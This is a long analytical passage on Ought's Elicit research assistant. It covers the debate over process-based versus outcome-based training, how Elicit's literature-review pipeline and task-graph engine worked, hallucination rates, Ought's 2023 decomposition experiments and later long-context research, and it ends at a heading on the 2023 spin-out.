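Ought's admission that end-to-end training almost always wins on any single metric is more awkward for a product than for the essay. Ought's main reply was that the tasks it cared about most have no metric, so end-to-end training can't get started. That may hold for the effects of a policy thirty years from now. But a product with thousands of users produces metrics every day. Elicit's users could mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and Ought tracked how many came back each month. A competitor with the same kind of data could train a whole system on it, so by going to market, Ought chose to compete where end-to-end training works best.

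A process-based system could still compete if users care how it reached its answer. Ratings record whether an answer looks right, and researchers may want more than that. Ought said it had started with researchers partly because they have high standards for reasoning and often value process as much as results. If enough customers are like this, a system that records its steps is a better product than an equally accurate one that doesn't. Byun explained in 2024 that training a model for each step also makes it easier to find where something went wrong. The strategy therefore depends on how many customers want to check the work and how much they will pay to do so.

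The founders still saw this as unresolved in 2026. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that their central design problem had always been to keep the system transparent and systematic without losing the flexibility and power of the models. If they fixed the steps too rigidly, she said, they would run into the bitter lesson. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that all the models were now trained on outcomes. He thought the original problem remained, and that it was an open question how much of the solution would involve checking process rather than checking outputs more carefully.

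### Who would keep the parts separate?

Ivan Vendrov, a LessWrong commenter, didn't believe the story about the self-regulating system. He agreed that a component that rejected every change that blurred the boundaries between the parts would keep the system process-based. But he asked why its maintainers would include one, since in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimize end to end for results.

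His objection addresses the weakest point of the story. The evaluating component rejects the change because of a rule that somebody gave it. The story shows that a system can stay process-based if its owners want it to, but Ought needed a reason for owners to keep wanting this while a competitor was improving its ratings by a few per cent a month.

Another commenter offered a real commercial reason to understand a system's parts. A system that learns only to score well on its training examples may behave badly in unfamiliar situations, and its owners will care about that even if they never think about catastrophe. This probably supports something weaker than Ought's rule, because an owner can reduce that risk with more varied training data or more testing and still train the parts together.

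Ought's own plans contain a mild version of the pressure that Vendrov described. Running a long chain of model calls is expensive. In the November 2022 post, Ought suggested recording the inputs and results of such a chain and, after a thousand or a hundred thousand examples, replacing it with a single model trained on the recordings. This is called distillation, a standard part of Christiano's amplification scheme. Ought considers it safer than training a model to please users, because the new model learns to imitate a process that people understood. But people could no longer inspect the separate steps, and part of the replacement's appeal is that it saves money.

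### Modules that share their costs

Vendrov thought process-based systems might also win through the economics of specialization. His example was a robotic arm. A developer can train one network to turn camera images directly into joint movements, or connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared description of objects. The general networks are expensive, but their cost can be spread across many products.

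Simple arithmetic shows when this works. Let *V* and *A* be the costs of training the general vision and action networks, *c* the cost of fitting them to one product, and *E* the cost of training a separate end-to-end network for that product. For *n* products, sharing is cheaper when

*V* + *A* + *nc* < *nE*, or equivalently *n* > (*V* + *A*) / (*E* − *c*) when *c* < *E*.

If the two general networks cost $10 million together, fitting them to each product costs $1 million, and a separate network for each product costs $4 million, sharing is cheaper from the fourth product onwards. Vendrov added the condition that training must cost more than running the finished system. If the shared networks are larger than a given arm needs, each movement costs a little more, and over billions of movements that could cancel the saving.

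His proposal has an advantage over Ought's account because it doesn't require anyone to care about keeping the parts separate. It also changes the argument that end-to-end training scrambles the notes passed between networks. When a network *f* writes notes for only one other network *g*, the two can drift into a private code without breaking anything else. If a hundred products read *f*'s notes, a new code that suits one product breaks the others, so the owners of *f* have a commercial reason to keep its output stable.

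But a stable output isn't necessarily human-readable. The shared description of objects could be a list of a thousand numbers that every product can use but nobody understands. Each network is also a black box that its developers trained on outcomes, so the result resembles Drexler's collection of AI services more than the iron-supplement process. Vendrov saw a version of this already happening in language processing, where nobody outside the largest companies trained models from scratch. He wasn't sure whether a large shared model fine-tuned for a particular task had the safety of a process-based system or an outcome-based one. The same question applied to Elicit, which ran some of its steps on fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

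### Whether many understandable parts make a safe whole

Vendrov also doubted that process-based systems are easier to make safe once they become complicated. He thought that if he knew what outcome a machine learning system had been optimized for, and in what environment, he could predict its behaviour and failures much better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs an attacker has chosen, but he thought it is probably easier to generate such inputs automatically for the machine learning system, and so to guard against them. He also considered it plausible that people should spend their limited supervision time on specifying the outcome better.

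Ought's plans give this some support. The product plan lists the accumulation of small errors among the problems of running very large graphs of tasks. If a result depends on 20 steps and each is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, the whole chain is right only about 82% of the time, even though each step does very well when tested alone. Ought proposed error correction and sanity checks that people could understand, with the system itself reasoning about how errors spread. According to the November post, the records of such reasoning can be very large and unpredictably shaped, with a lot of information at each point. Ought considered making them readable a hard interface design problem. Until someone solves it, a user may be able to understand any one step but can't realistically understand them all.

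Vendrov's confidence in prediction also has limits. Knowing what a system was optimized for is a good guide to its behavior while it stays in its training environment and lacks clever ways to cheat. Ought was worried about systems capable enough to find those ways. Someone could correctly predict that such a system will score highly without knowing how it will do so. Vendrov's preference for better outcome measures was reasonable for the systems of 2022, and the disagreement is mostly about what happens as systems become more capable.

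### Would Elicit speed up the wrong research?

A research tool helps people whatever they are researching. A reader commenting on the theory-of-change post asked whether Ought worried that Elicit would accelerate work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, or make companies, militaries and governments more competent without making them more careful. The reader suggested focusing less on a commercially successful product and more on designing safe systems.

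Stuhlmüller replied that he expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, by leading to more and better thinking about such risks and by shifting machine learning towards designs that are easier to align. He accepted that it would also advance capabilities somewhat. But he argued that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up capabilities research a lot, it would be just as useful elsewhere, including in safety research, so the benefits would grow along with the harm. He added that Ought, as a non-profit, had no obligation to succeed commercially and would pursue a product only as far as it supported aligned reasoning.

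The argument about growth shows less than it was meant to. If harm and benefit both double, the net effect doubles too, so a net harm would get larger. Whether the tool does more good than harm depends on which kind of research gains more from each hour people spend with it. A user commenting on Ought's *Elicit*, the LessWrong version of the product plan, found the tool far more useful for general machine learning and capabilities work than for alignment, and had almost given up on using it for alignment after several searches turned up nothing. The user thought this was because much alignment research appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Elicit didn't seem to cover. One person's experience is weak evidence, but Stuhlmüller admitted in his reply that Ought wasn't yet supporting safety research very well, though he said it was moving in that direction. He also thought it would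 be surprising if Elicit did much for capabilities compared with the tools and organizations explicitly trying to advance them.

On misuse, Stuhlmüller said that Ought favoured altruistic people when choosing whom to work with and give access to, and that it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit. This policy was sensible for a small product that Ought controlled, but it conflicted with the hope that others would copy the design. The reader had pointed out that a public product would be fairly easy to replicate, and Ought would have no say over who used the copies. Careful reasoning might also do less good than Ought expected. In a follow-up, the reader observed that important institutions often fail to act even on dangers they can predict reasonably well, such as pandemics, so better planning might not make them more careful. Stuhlmüller answered that Ought was reporting its current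 guess, would study Elicit's effects and would change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

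## How Elicit's literature review worked in 2021 and 2022

Elicit began as a forecasting tool, although literature review was the first idea its founders considered. Byun told Latent Space they had dropped it because they expected many other people to build such tools. They helped forecasters turn vague beliefs about questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan into probability distributions. After a few months they decided the main obstacle to forecasting was the research behind a forecast. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could do many language tasks after seeing a few examples, and Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* offered forecasters an assistant built on it. A user defined an action by giving a few examples, and Elicit applied it to thousands of publications or datasets. Researchers could also brainstorm questions and create their own search engines.

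Early in 2021 Ought tried a feature called composite tasks, which was closer to the tower of assistants from factored cognition. GPT-3 brainstormed research questions and then split each one into subquestions. Byun recalled that the feature was overwhelming and didn't work. In the version of Elicit that attracted users, Ought's staff chose a fixed series of steps for one kind of task, and the models only carried them out.

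### Why literature review

Ought chose literature review largely because users asked for it. Elicit's landing page explained almost nothing, but people signed up anyway, and a form asked them why. About 30% of the researchers who signed up said they most needed help with literature review, by far the largest group. Byun was reluctant because the task sounded hard and she worried about getting lost in academia. She agreed, but wanted the team to launch a feature every week and double the number of users every month, so that they would find out quickly if the idea was bad.

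Stuhlmüller built the first version in a weekend. A user could ask how creatine affects cognition and get back a list of claims based on papers. He told Latent Space that both the claims and the papers were often irrelevant. The team printed out examples and hung them on the wall to shame themselves into improving the product.

The choice also suited Ought's preference for users who care about method. The most thorough kind of literature review, the systematic review, follows an explicit procedure that other people should be able to reproduce. Byun said a typical one takes about five people more than a year. They might start with 10,000 papers, narrow them to a few hundred or as few as 50, and extract the key details from each. Two people usually do the extraction and a third reviews it. Ought could copy this procedure and measure Elicit against it. It also hoped to study how a novice with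 good tools could reproduce an expert's judgements, as practice for a time when people must supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### One question, about ten subtasks

By April 2022 the literature review combined about ten subtasks. Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022) describes how they worked as of 25 April. A convenient question to follow through the system is "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?", an example from Byun and Stuhlmüller's essay for the OECD.

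Elicit first removed common words such as "the" from the question, then searched Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for the remaining keywords and retrieved the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results. A small version of GPT-3 ranked them by relevance to the question. T5, a Google language model that Ought had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task, did a second round of ranking. Elicit kept the top eight papers for the next steps.

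The ranking models could recognize a relevant paper even if its wording differed from the question's. But the keyword search had to find the paper first, so one on creatine and memory that never used the word "cognition" might not reach the models. Users could partly get around this by starring good results. Elicit then looked for candidates among the papers that the starred ones cited and the papers that cited them, as many researchers do by hand.

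For each of the eight papers, another GPT-3 model wrote one sentence on what the abstract implied about creatine and cognition. Ought had fine-tuned this model on roughly 2,000 examples, each with a question, an abstract and a takeaway. Ought first labelled the column of these sentences "Answer to your question", then changed it to "Takeaway from abstract" because the first label sounded too strong and didn't make clear where the answer came from. For a yes/no question, such as whether creatine improves cognition, a separate model predicted which answer the takeaway supported.

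Elicit also sorted the studies by type. It identified randomized controlled trials with an older kind of classifier that checks which words appear in a text and ignores their order. Language models filled in other columns, including the population, number of participants, intervention, dose and outcome. For some of these, Elicit's prompts required GPT-3 to answer in one phrase or sentence, use only the extract provided, and state when the paper did not mention the answer. Users could add columns for their own questions.

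When a user opened a paper's details, Elicit searched the papers that cited it for likely criticism of its methods. In the August 2022 session, Ought presented this feature as a protection against one-sided reading. For the same reason, Elicit did not rank papers higher for having many citations, so that papers by less famous authors had a fair chance of appearing.

Elicit's literature review was process-based in most of the ways Ought intended, since Ought trained several of the steps on examples of each step rather than training one network to imitate finished reviews. But Elicit couldn't yet decide which studies to trust, which is one of a reviewer's most important jobs. Ought warned that Elicit summarized bad studies just as it summarized good ones. Users had to judge quality themselves from details such as the sample size, the study type and the critiques.

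### The task-graph engine

Running all these steps one after another would have been slow, because the largest language models took more than a second per query and filling five columns for eight papers required 40 queries. Ought built an engine that treated the workflow as a graph of tasks. Engineers specified only which tasks depended on which others. For example, the takeaways depended on the ranking, which determined which eight papers to summarize. The engine distributed the work across computers and ran in parallel all tasks whose dependencies were complete.

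With enough computers, the total time depends only on the longest chain of dependent tasks. If search and ranking take three seconds and are followed by 40 independent one-second queries, the whole process takes 43 seconds when the queries run one at a time and about four seconds when they run in parallel. Elicit also displayed partial results as soon as it had them, so users could read paper titles before the models had written the takeaways.

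Ought thought this was probably one of the most compositional uses of language models in the world. But much of the composition consisted of asking the same few questions about each paper separately. Deeper composition, which breaks a question into several layers of smaller ones, was still mostly a plan.

Ought's question "Was this a double-blind study?" is one of the deeper kind. Brady said that questions like this, about the strength of evidence, take up a lot of researchers' time. In a task graph, the branches for participants and researchers can run at the same time. If one call finds four paragraphs about placebos, four more calls can each check one in parallel. The participants' branch has no answer until all four finish and another call establishes whether participants knew which group they were in.

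If the final answer is wrong, a person can look for the call that caused the mistake. For example, the first call may have missed the only paragraph that described the placebo, in which case all four checks were correct but the conclusion was still false. The decomposition can also be wrong. A trial that compares two identical-looking drugs can be double-blind without a placebo, so the absence of a placebo doesn't rule out double-blinding. An expert who read the list of subquestions could spot this flaw, which is the advantage Ought was hoping for. In April 2022 Elicit also worked only from abstracts, which often leave out such details.

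As part of its roadmap for Elicit, Ought was building a search engine for 200 million abstracts and 66 million full papers. It also wanted Elicit to help judge whether a study was biased or likely to replicate, and to break questions into smaller ones itself. If a researcher asked "What was the effect?", Elicit would list the populations in the study, the interventions for each population and the outcomes for each intervention, then find the size and significance of every effect. A study with two populations, three interventions for each population and four outcomes for each intervention would have 24 effects to find.

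Ought wanted to break whole reviews into steps in a similar way. For a question about caffeine and longevity, Elicit might propose finding the 1,000 most relevant papers, keeping those published after 2015, selecting the randomized trials, and removing any that had fewer than 100 participants or studied animals. The researcher could adjust these steps and inspect each one afterwards.

### Making the takeaways faithful

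Ought's most detailed account of training a single step is about the model that wrote the takeaways. Ought first tried few-shot prompting, which means including a few examples of the task in the model's input without changing the model. The resulting claims were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some were hallucinated, meaning that the abstract didn't support them. Ought called this "capable but unaligned", because GPT-3 had the whole abstract and could have repeated the most relevant sentence. Byun later said this happened because nobody had trained the models of the time to be faithful to a text, so they produced an answer whether or not the abstract contained one.

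In the last quarter of 2021, Ought switched to a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. The claims became more relevant and easier to understand, but the model hallucinated more at first, possibly because some of the example takeaways went slightly beyond their abstracts and taught it to do the same. Ought fine-tuned the model again on a series of better datasets, which reduced hallucination without making the claims less relevant.

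OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), which announced the fine-tuning service, presents the switch from prompting to fine-tuning as a simple success. It reports that the results became 24% easier to understand, 17% more accurate and 33% better overall. OpenAI was selling the service, and the announcement doesn't explain how these figures were measured. They are compatible with Ought's account if they come from a later round of fine-tuning.

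In April 2022, a commenter on Ought's product plan warned that a wrong figure could be dangerous in medicine and asked how Ought dealt with hallucination. Ought replied that it had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, mostly by training the model to imitate good examples, but that this was "obviously still unacceptable". At that rate, a page of eight takeaways has a 57% chance of containing at least one misrepresentation if errors are independent (1 − 0.9⁸). Ought told users to think of Elicit's output overall as 80–90% accurate and to check it against the papers.

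This experience supports part of the case for process-based systems. Because writing the takeaway was a separate task, Ought could check whether the abstract supported the takeaway and train the model to write ones that were supported, instead of relying on users' ratings of the whole results page. But the improvement came from better examples for one model, not from splitting the task further. Ought listed decomposition among the remedies it wanted to try next, along with verifier models, debate and learning from human preferences, and later tested whether decomposition made answers more accurate.

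At the start of 2023, an intern at Ought tried another approach, based on a method that the AI company Anthropic had just published. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that the intern wrote down criteria for a good summary, including that everything in it must appear in the abstract, and then used reinforcement learning to train an open-source model to meet them. The model learned from a score on its output, but the score covered only the summarizing step.

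### Who used Elicit, and why

In April 2022 about 1,500 people were using Elicit each month, and more than 150 of them used it on more than five days a month. In a given month, 60% of users had also used it in an earlier month. In a February survey by Ought, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away. Technology companies aim for 40%, according to Ought. By the August session, Ought reported that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. The number of monthly users had therefore doubled roughly every six weeks, which was slower than Byun's target but fast for a product that spread entirely by word of mouth.

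These figures are good evidence that people found Elicit useful, but they don't show how useful. Elicit was free apart from voluntary donations, and Ought's staff agreed that people paying for it would be one of the best signs of its value. Users said it saved them one or two hours a week, but nobody had checked this. Ought was considering a randomized trial but hadn't run one. People who answer a feedback survey probably also like the product more than those who don't. At least 8% of Elicit's users had ties to effective altruism or the related rationality community, where Ought was well known.

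It is harder to tell whether the process-based design contributed to Elicit's popularity. In the February survey, respondents found Elicit most useful for finding papers (7.8 out of 10) and defining research questions (7.1). They found it less useful for understanding papers and for systematic reviews, where careful step-by-step reasoning matters more. Ordinary search engines also retrieve results in one step and rank them in another, so users' satisfaction with Elicit's search is weak evidence for Ought's approach.

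In *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for academic discovery* (2022), Aaron Tay, a university librarian, described testing Elicit after Ought contacted him. The table of papers impressed him most because he could add any column he liked, while an older tool offered only standard ones. He also found mistakes. When he asked about the sensitivity of rapid COVID-19 tests, one result gave the false negative rate instead. Elicit also failed to identify the country in three studies of the minimum wage, although it had described the population in one of them as poorer working Americans. The table depended on composition, since Elicit filled each cell by asking one question about one paper, but Tay would presumably have liked it just as much if a single model had produced it. In a later review for his library, he praised Elicit's features and found its user experience more polished than that of similar tools.

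In *Initial Notes on Elicit*, Krycho, an early user, praised something close to what Ought cared about. He liked that every piece of data linked to its source and that the interface encouraged him to read the paper. This suggests that some customers value inspection, although links to sources don't require a process-based design and Krycho was describing his first evening with the tool.

Elicit also had very little competition. Byun and Stuhlmüller claimed in their OECD essay that it was the only research assistant built on large language models like GPT-3. They compared it with Google Scholar, whose results often included confusing sentence fragments, and with GPT-3 on its own, which wrote coherent answers that researchers couldn't verify. People who preferred Elicit to Google Scholar may simply have liked having a language model summarize the papers. Those who preferred it to GPT-3 may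 have wanted real papers behind the answers, which any system connected to a search engine could have provided.

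## What decomposition gained in Ought's 2023 tests

By late 2022 Elicit had thousands of users, but Ought still hadn't shown that splitting a task into more steps improved the answers. In January 2023 Reppert and colleagues published tests on three tasks: working out whether a clinical trial used a placebo, following participants through a trial, and answering questions about papers on natural language processing (NLP). In each case they started from Elicit's existing method and ended with a much more accurate program.

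Ought's researchers still thought process supervision was ahead of outcome-based training, but only because language models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They cited a study in which models failed about 40% of the composite questions whose subquestions they could all answer. They expected that, without scalable infrastructure for process supervision, outcome-based training "will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Their paper offered two pieces of that infrastructure, a routine for improving compositions and a tool for debugging them.

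### The loop and the debugger

Iterated decomposition is a loop that a developer runs by hand. The developer starts with the simplest composition that could do the task, such as one step that finds the most relevant part of a paper and another that answers from it. They run it on papers with known answers, score the results and trace each wrong answer to the step that failed. They then fix that step and run everything again, repeating the process until the results are good or the time or money runs out.

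In iterated decomposition, the fix can be a further split, a reworded prompt, more context or an instruction to reason before answering, so the gains don't always come from decomposition itself.

Tracing errors by hand is impractical when a program makes hundreds of model calls, so Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, which records every function's inputs and outputs. A developer can follow a run through a tree to a single call, or list all calls to one function in a table and sort them. For each call, the developer can see the source code and the full prompt, with inserted text in a different colour from the fixed wording. According to the package description, *Interactive Composition Explorer*, people can also take the model's place in a program, much as participants did in Ought's earlier experiments.

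Ought (2022) released ICE that October along with the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial for programmers. The *Primer* starts with a single question to a model and works up to debates, checks on individual reasoning steps, and subquestions that have their own subquestions. In the last chapters, the model chooses its next action. *Long Texts*, the chapter closest to Elicit, classifies each paragraph of a paper by whether it answers the question, then prompts a model to answer using the most promising paragraphs.

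Ought hoped that other developers would build on this work, and a few did. By March 2026, Ought's GitHub repository for ICE had 563 stars and 70 forks, or copies of the code. An outside developer's *langchain-visualizer* adapts the ICE display for LangChain, another library for chaining model calls. This is modest uptake for a tool meant to help process-based systems keep up with the rest of the field.

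### Finding the placebo

The placebo task was to decide whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Reviewers need this information to judge how far to trust a trial. Ought also chose the task because it was fairly easy, and wanted to try decomposition where success was likely.

Elicit's existing method used a ranking model, monoT5, to select the paragraph that best matched the question. A version of GPT-3 then answered from that paragraph alone. This method classified 34 of 48 trials correctly (71%) and described 5 of 20 placebos correctly (25%). All 14 misclassified trials did have a placebo, but the ranking model had not selected the passage that made this clearest. In a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis, for example, it selected a paragraph comparing the results of the vitamin C and placebo groups rather than the passage explaining that the placebo was 5% dextrose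 in water.

The new program had two branches. Reppert and colleagues illustrate them with a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. The first branch imitates how a careful person would reason about the trial's arms, the groups that receive different treatments:

1. The model compares paragraphs in pairs, asking which one says more about what the arms were. From the best paragraphs it concludes that they were azithromycin and placebo.
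2. It ranks the paragraphs again for each arm and writes a description. The placebo group received the liquid that carries the drug, in an identical bottle.
3. It decides that one of the arms looks like a placebo.
4. It considers whether participants could tell which arm they were in, and answers yes, although it has just written that the bottles were identical.
5. Because of that answer, the branch returns "unclear".

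The second branch checks separately whether each paragraph shows that the trial used a placebo, then combines the results with a fixed rule. If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the branch returns "no". Otherwise, it returns "yes" if at least one paragraph shows that there was a placebo, and "no" if none does. In the azithromycin paper, one paragraph describes how the placebo was bottled, so the branch returns "yes". The program accepts a "yes" from either branch unless the other contradicts it, so its final answer is also "yes". To describe the placebo, it ranks the paragraphs again and bases its answer on the highest-ranked ones.

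This program classified 47 of the 48 trials correctly (98%) and described 13 of the 20 placebos correctly (65%). But when the developers looked at the traces in ICE, they found that almost all the improvement in classification came from the second branch. Whenever the first branch tentatively identified a placebo arm, it also decided that participants might know which arm they were in, so it returned "unclear". The finding shows the value of inspection, since nobody could have learned this from the final score, but it also casts doubt on the idea that a system improves when its steps copy human reasoning.

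The developers then wrote a rule that used no language model. It answered "no placebo" if the paper contained words like "open-label" (meaning everyone knows who gets which treatment), and otherwise answered "placebo" if the paper contained words like "placebo". It was right on 45 of 48 trials (94%), two fewer than the full program. The classification result therefore provides very little evidence about complex reasoning.

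The keyword rule could describe only 2 of the 20 placebos, so the improvement in descriptions from 5 to 13 is the stronger evidence for decomposition. The gain is large, but the sample is very small. It also overlaps with the gain in classification, because Elicit's method produced no description of placebos it had classified as absent. This accounted for 14 of its 15 failures, although in those cases it also hadn't found the passages needed for a description.

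### Following participants through a trial

In the second study, the program had to name the trials in a paper and the arms of each trial, then describe adherence, or how well participants in each arm kept to the treatment. Adherence was the hardest part because papers discuss it in many different ways. Elicit's method made 64 errors on 135 arms. In 51 of those errors, it replied that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and each time the ranking model had given it a paragraph that didn't mention adherence.

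The most useful fix was a new way of selecting paragraphs. The program gave the GPT-3 model a question and one paragraph, then measured how likely the model was to reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the model assigns the *t* pieces of that sentence the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

A low score suggests that the paragraph contains the answer. The program kept all the paragraphs that looked relevant enough, in their original order, whereas Elicit's method had kept only the top one. For adherence, the share of relevant paragraphs found rose from 9% to 76%. A fine-tuned classifier did about as well, but it needed labelled data and was harder to interpret.

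The second fix was to add worked examples from experts to the prompt for the answering step, which showed the model how much detail to give. For one trial, the model's answer without the examples included only that both groups had complied well, while the answer with them added that participants had taken in about 400 kcal a day from the supplement.

In the third study, the developers applied the same method to 100 questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about NLP papers, with answers from NLP experts.

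| Task | Cases | Elicit's method | New paragraph selection | New selection and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the trials | 50 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Naming the arms | 50 | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| Describing adherence | 135 | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Questions about NLP papers | 100 | 38% | 55% | 69% |

The QASPER result is encouraging because a method the developers had worked out on medical trials transferred to a different field. An answer counted as correct if it meant the same as the expert's. On a stricter measure, word overlap with the expert's answer, the score rose from 15% to 32%.

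The program kept Elicit's two existing stages, selecting and then answering. Better selection accounted for about three quarters of the gain on the arms task and roughly half on the other tasks. The rest came from the worked examples, which don't divide the task any further.

The developers also tried adding stages. One reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded any that seemed unnecessary. Another filled in context from earlier in the paper, such as what "it" referred to. Adding either stage to the new selection method lowered accuracy on adherence from 61% to 54%. Both also made the program worse at naming arms but better at naming trials. As with the second layer in Ought's film-review experiment, the extra decomposition brought no reliable benefit. The tests do support the claim that a system with separate steps is easier to repair, since the developers could see that selection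 was failing and replace the method.

The adherence scores are easy to misread because the papers gave no information on adherence for 79 of the 135 arms. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, higher than Elicit's method and several of the modified versions. The final program scored 70%, only about 11 points better. But it missed adherence information for 18 arms instead of 51, a much bigger improvement for someone who needs that information than the overall scores suggest. It also made more errors of the opposite kind, reporting adherence for 12 arms where the paper had none, up from six.

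### The influence of the known answers

Reppert and colleagues wanted their decompositions to reflect good reasoning and to raise accuracy. When these goals conflict, a developer who has the correct answers will tend to favor accuracy. The branch about trial arms best matched their idea of good reasoning, but anyone trying to save money would cut it first.

Some of the prompts Ought tried were even further from how a person would choose to reason. One presented the adherence task as an exercise from a nonexistent textbook, because a textbook answer is unlikely to go beyond the text provided. Ought found that this discouraged hallucination, but didn't evaluate such prompts systematically. A person can understand why the prompt works, but requiring only that is a weaker constraint than the phrase "supervise process, not outcomes" suggests.

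The known answers may also have made the results look somewhat better than they were. The developers designed the placebo program after reading a separate set of papers and reported its accuracy on a held-out test set. But the errors they analyse in detail match the totals for the test set, including the 14 misclassified trials and the 64 errors on adherence. The test was less independent than it appears if they saw those errors before they finished improving the programs, but not if they analysed them afterwards.

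They also corrected mistakes in the answer key as they noticed them during evaluation. This made the key more accurate, but it can favour a program if people examine its apparent errors more closely than its apparent successes. The statistical test for adherence treated all 135 answers as independent, although many came from the same paper. The authors acknowledge that this makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

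### How errors build up

If ten independent steps are each right 98% of the time, all ten will be right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With 50 steps, the figure is 36%. For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each one has to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Running each step three times and taking the majority answer can raise the reliability of a step from 98% to about 99.9%, and that of the ten-step chain to about 99%. But this costs three times as much, and it helps less when the model makes the same mistake on repeated calls.

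The harm a mistake does also depends on how the program combines its steps. In the placebo program, most missed clues do no harm, because one clear paragraph is enough for a "yes". A false "no placebo" does much more harm because it overrides all the other replies. If a paper has 60 paragraphs and the model makes this mistake independently on 1% of them, there is a 45% chance that a wrong reply will decide the answer. The high score on classification suggests that such mistakes were rare, perhaps because the model could answer "unclear".

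Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses that come from splitting a long text into pieces. They define fidelity as the share of the ideal score that a system keeps, and show that it is a product of three parts:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregation) × ρ(model)

The task term covers connections between pieces that are lost when the text is split and that even perfect later steps can't recover. The aggregation term covers mistakes in combining good partial answers, and the model term covers mistakes in the partial answers themselves. The terms multiply, so if they are 95%, 95% and 90%, the system keeps about 81% of the ideal score.

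A good plan can reduce the first loss. For example, several workers might have to find the second-smallest number in a list when each sees only part of it. If each returns only the smallest number in its part, the answer may be lost, because the two smallest numbers in the list could be in the same part. Each worker therefore has to return the two smallest numbers it sees. Ought's film-review judges had a harder version of this problem, since nobody knew in advance which details of a review they would need.

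Better models make each step more reliable, and Reppert and colleagues expected this to make process supervision more feasible. If each step's reliability rises from 98% to 99.8%, the reliability of a ten-step chain rises from 82% to 98%. However, better models can also do more of the task in one call.

### Models that can read the whole paper

For the placebo task, the developers also tried giving the GPT-3 model as much of the paper as would fit, without splitting it up. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 3,000 words including its reply. This approach scored 69% on classification and 30% on description, about the same as Elicit's method and well below the new program. The comparison shows that processing a whole paper in pieces worked better than giving the model only part of it, which is a much weaker result than beating a model that reads everything.

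One of Ought's measurements suggests that a model with a longer limit, able to read the whole paper and reliably find the relevant passages, might have beaten the finished program without anyone refining the steps. Elicit's original answering step scored 77% on adherence when it was given exactly the right paragraphs, without worked examples or any other improvement. The finished program scored 70%.

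Models can now take in far more than one paper. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives GPT-5's limit as 272,000 tokens and reports that leading models can reliably find a single planted fact in more than a million tokens of text. The same kind of problem limited Elicit's method in 2023, though finding a planted fact is easier than recognizing a vague remark about adherence.

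*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about news articles and on a harder version of QASPER in which the relevant paper is mixed with ten others. Systems that retrieve passages by similarity were much better at finding one relevant passage than at finding all the passages a question needed. Cutting documents into pieces also removed information about which document a passage came from. Models that read the full text avoided both problems. The evidence is limited, since the proprietary models answered only 50 questions on each dataset. In the news test, the full-text models received a small collection that always contained the right articles, while the retrieval systems had to search all 609, so Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating the news results as a direct comparison.

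Complex pipelines have also lost some of their advantage over simple ones. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) compares complex multi-stage systems with a simple one that retrieves passages and presents them in their original order. According to Banerjee and colleagues' summary of the result, a well-tuned single stage can match the complex systems when both can process the same amount of text. Ought's best program for adherence and QASPER was already close to this simple design.

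Ought also objected to putting a whole paper in the prompt because users couldn't see which part the answer came from. Banerjee and colleagues address this by asking the model to cite the lines that support its answer. Users can then check those lines without the task being divided, but the models sometimes cited only part of the evidence when an answer depended on two passages. A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the cited line, whereas a composition can limit the answering step to the selected paragraphs.

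Splitting still raises accuracy when a text is very long or when the answer depends on nearly all of it. Xu and colleagues prove that splitting must be more accurate beyond some length if a single model's losses grow faster than the length of the text and the loss on each piece stays bounded. In their experiments, weaker models working on pieces often beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. That length depends on the model and the task. With current models, a single trial report is probably too short, but a systematic review of hundreds of papers may well be long enough.

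The clearest recent gains come from the system that Zhang and colleagues built. It stores the text outside the model, which writes code to search it, split it up and call a second model on the parts. On a test that requires labelling almost every entry in a 131,000-token text and combining the labels, GPT-5 alone scored 44 and the system scored 56. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58, although the text was only 32,000 tokens long. When the system could write code but not call a second model, it scored 36 on the first test and 44 on the second, so the extra calls mattered. The average cost per question rose from 14 to 43 cents on the first test and from 16 to 33 cents on the second. The tests had only 50 and 20 questions, and the researchers created the second one themselves. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may need less help.

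In Ought's tests, a developer designed the steps and examined why they failed. Reppert and colleagues hoped that once models did most of this work, people would still be able to understand in principle how the models solved a task. Zhang and colleagues' system partly automates the design, since the model decides how to split each text as it goes. Its code and model calls leave a record that a person can read, but the researchers built it to improve performance on long texts, and judged it by accuracy and cost. They also trained a small model on 1,000 runs by a larger model so that it could split texts itself, and its performance improved by a median of 28%. The small model learned from another model's attempts how to divide a task, whereas Ought's developers had started from how they would do the task themselves.

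## The spin-out of Elicit in 2023 and the company since

On 25 September 2023, eight months after the decomposition tests came out, Ought's board announced that Ought had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit. Most of the staff had moved there too. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, and said it might become active again if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

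### How Ought made the sale

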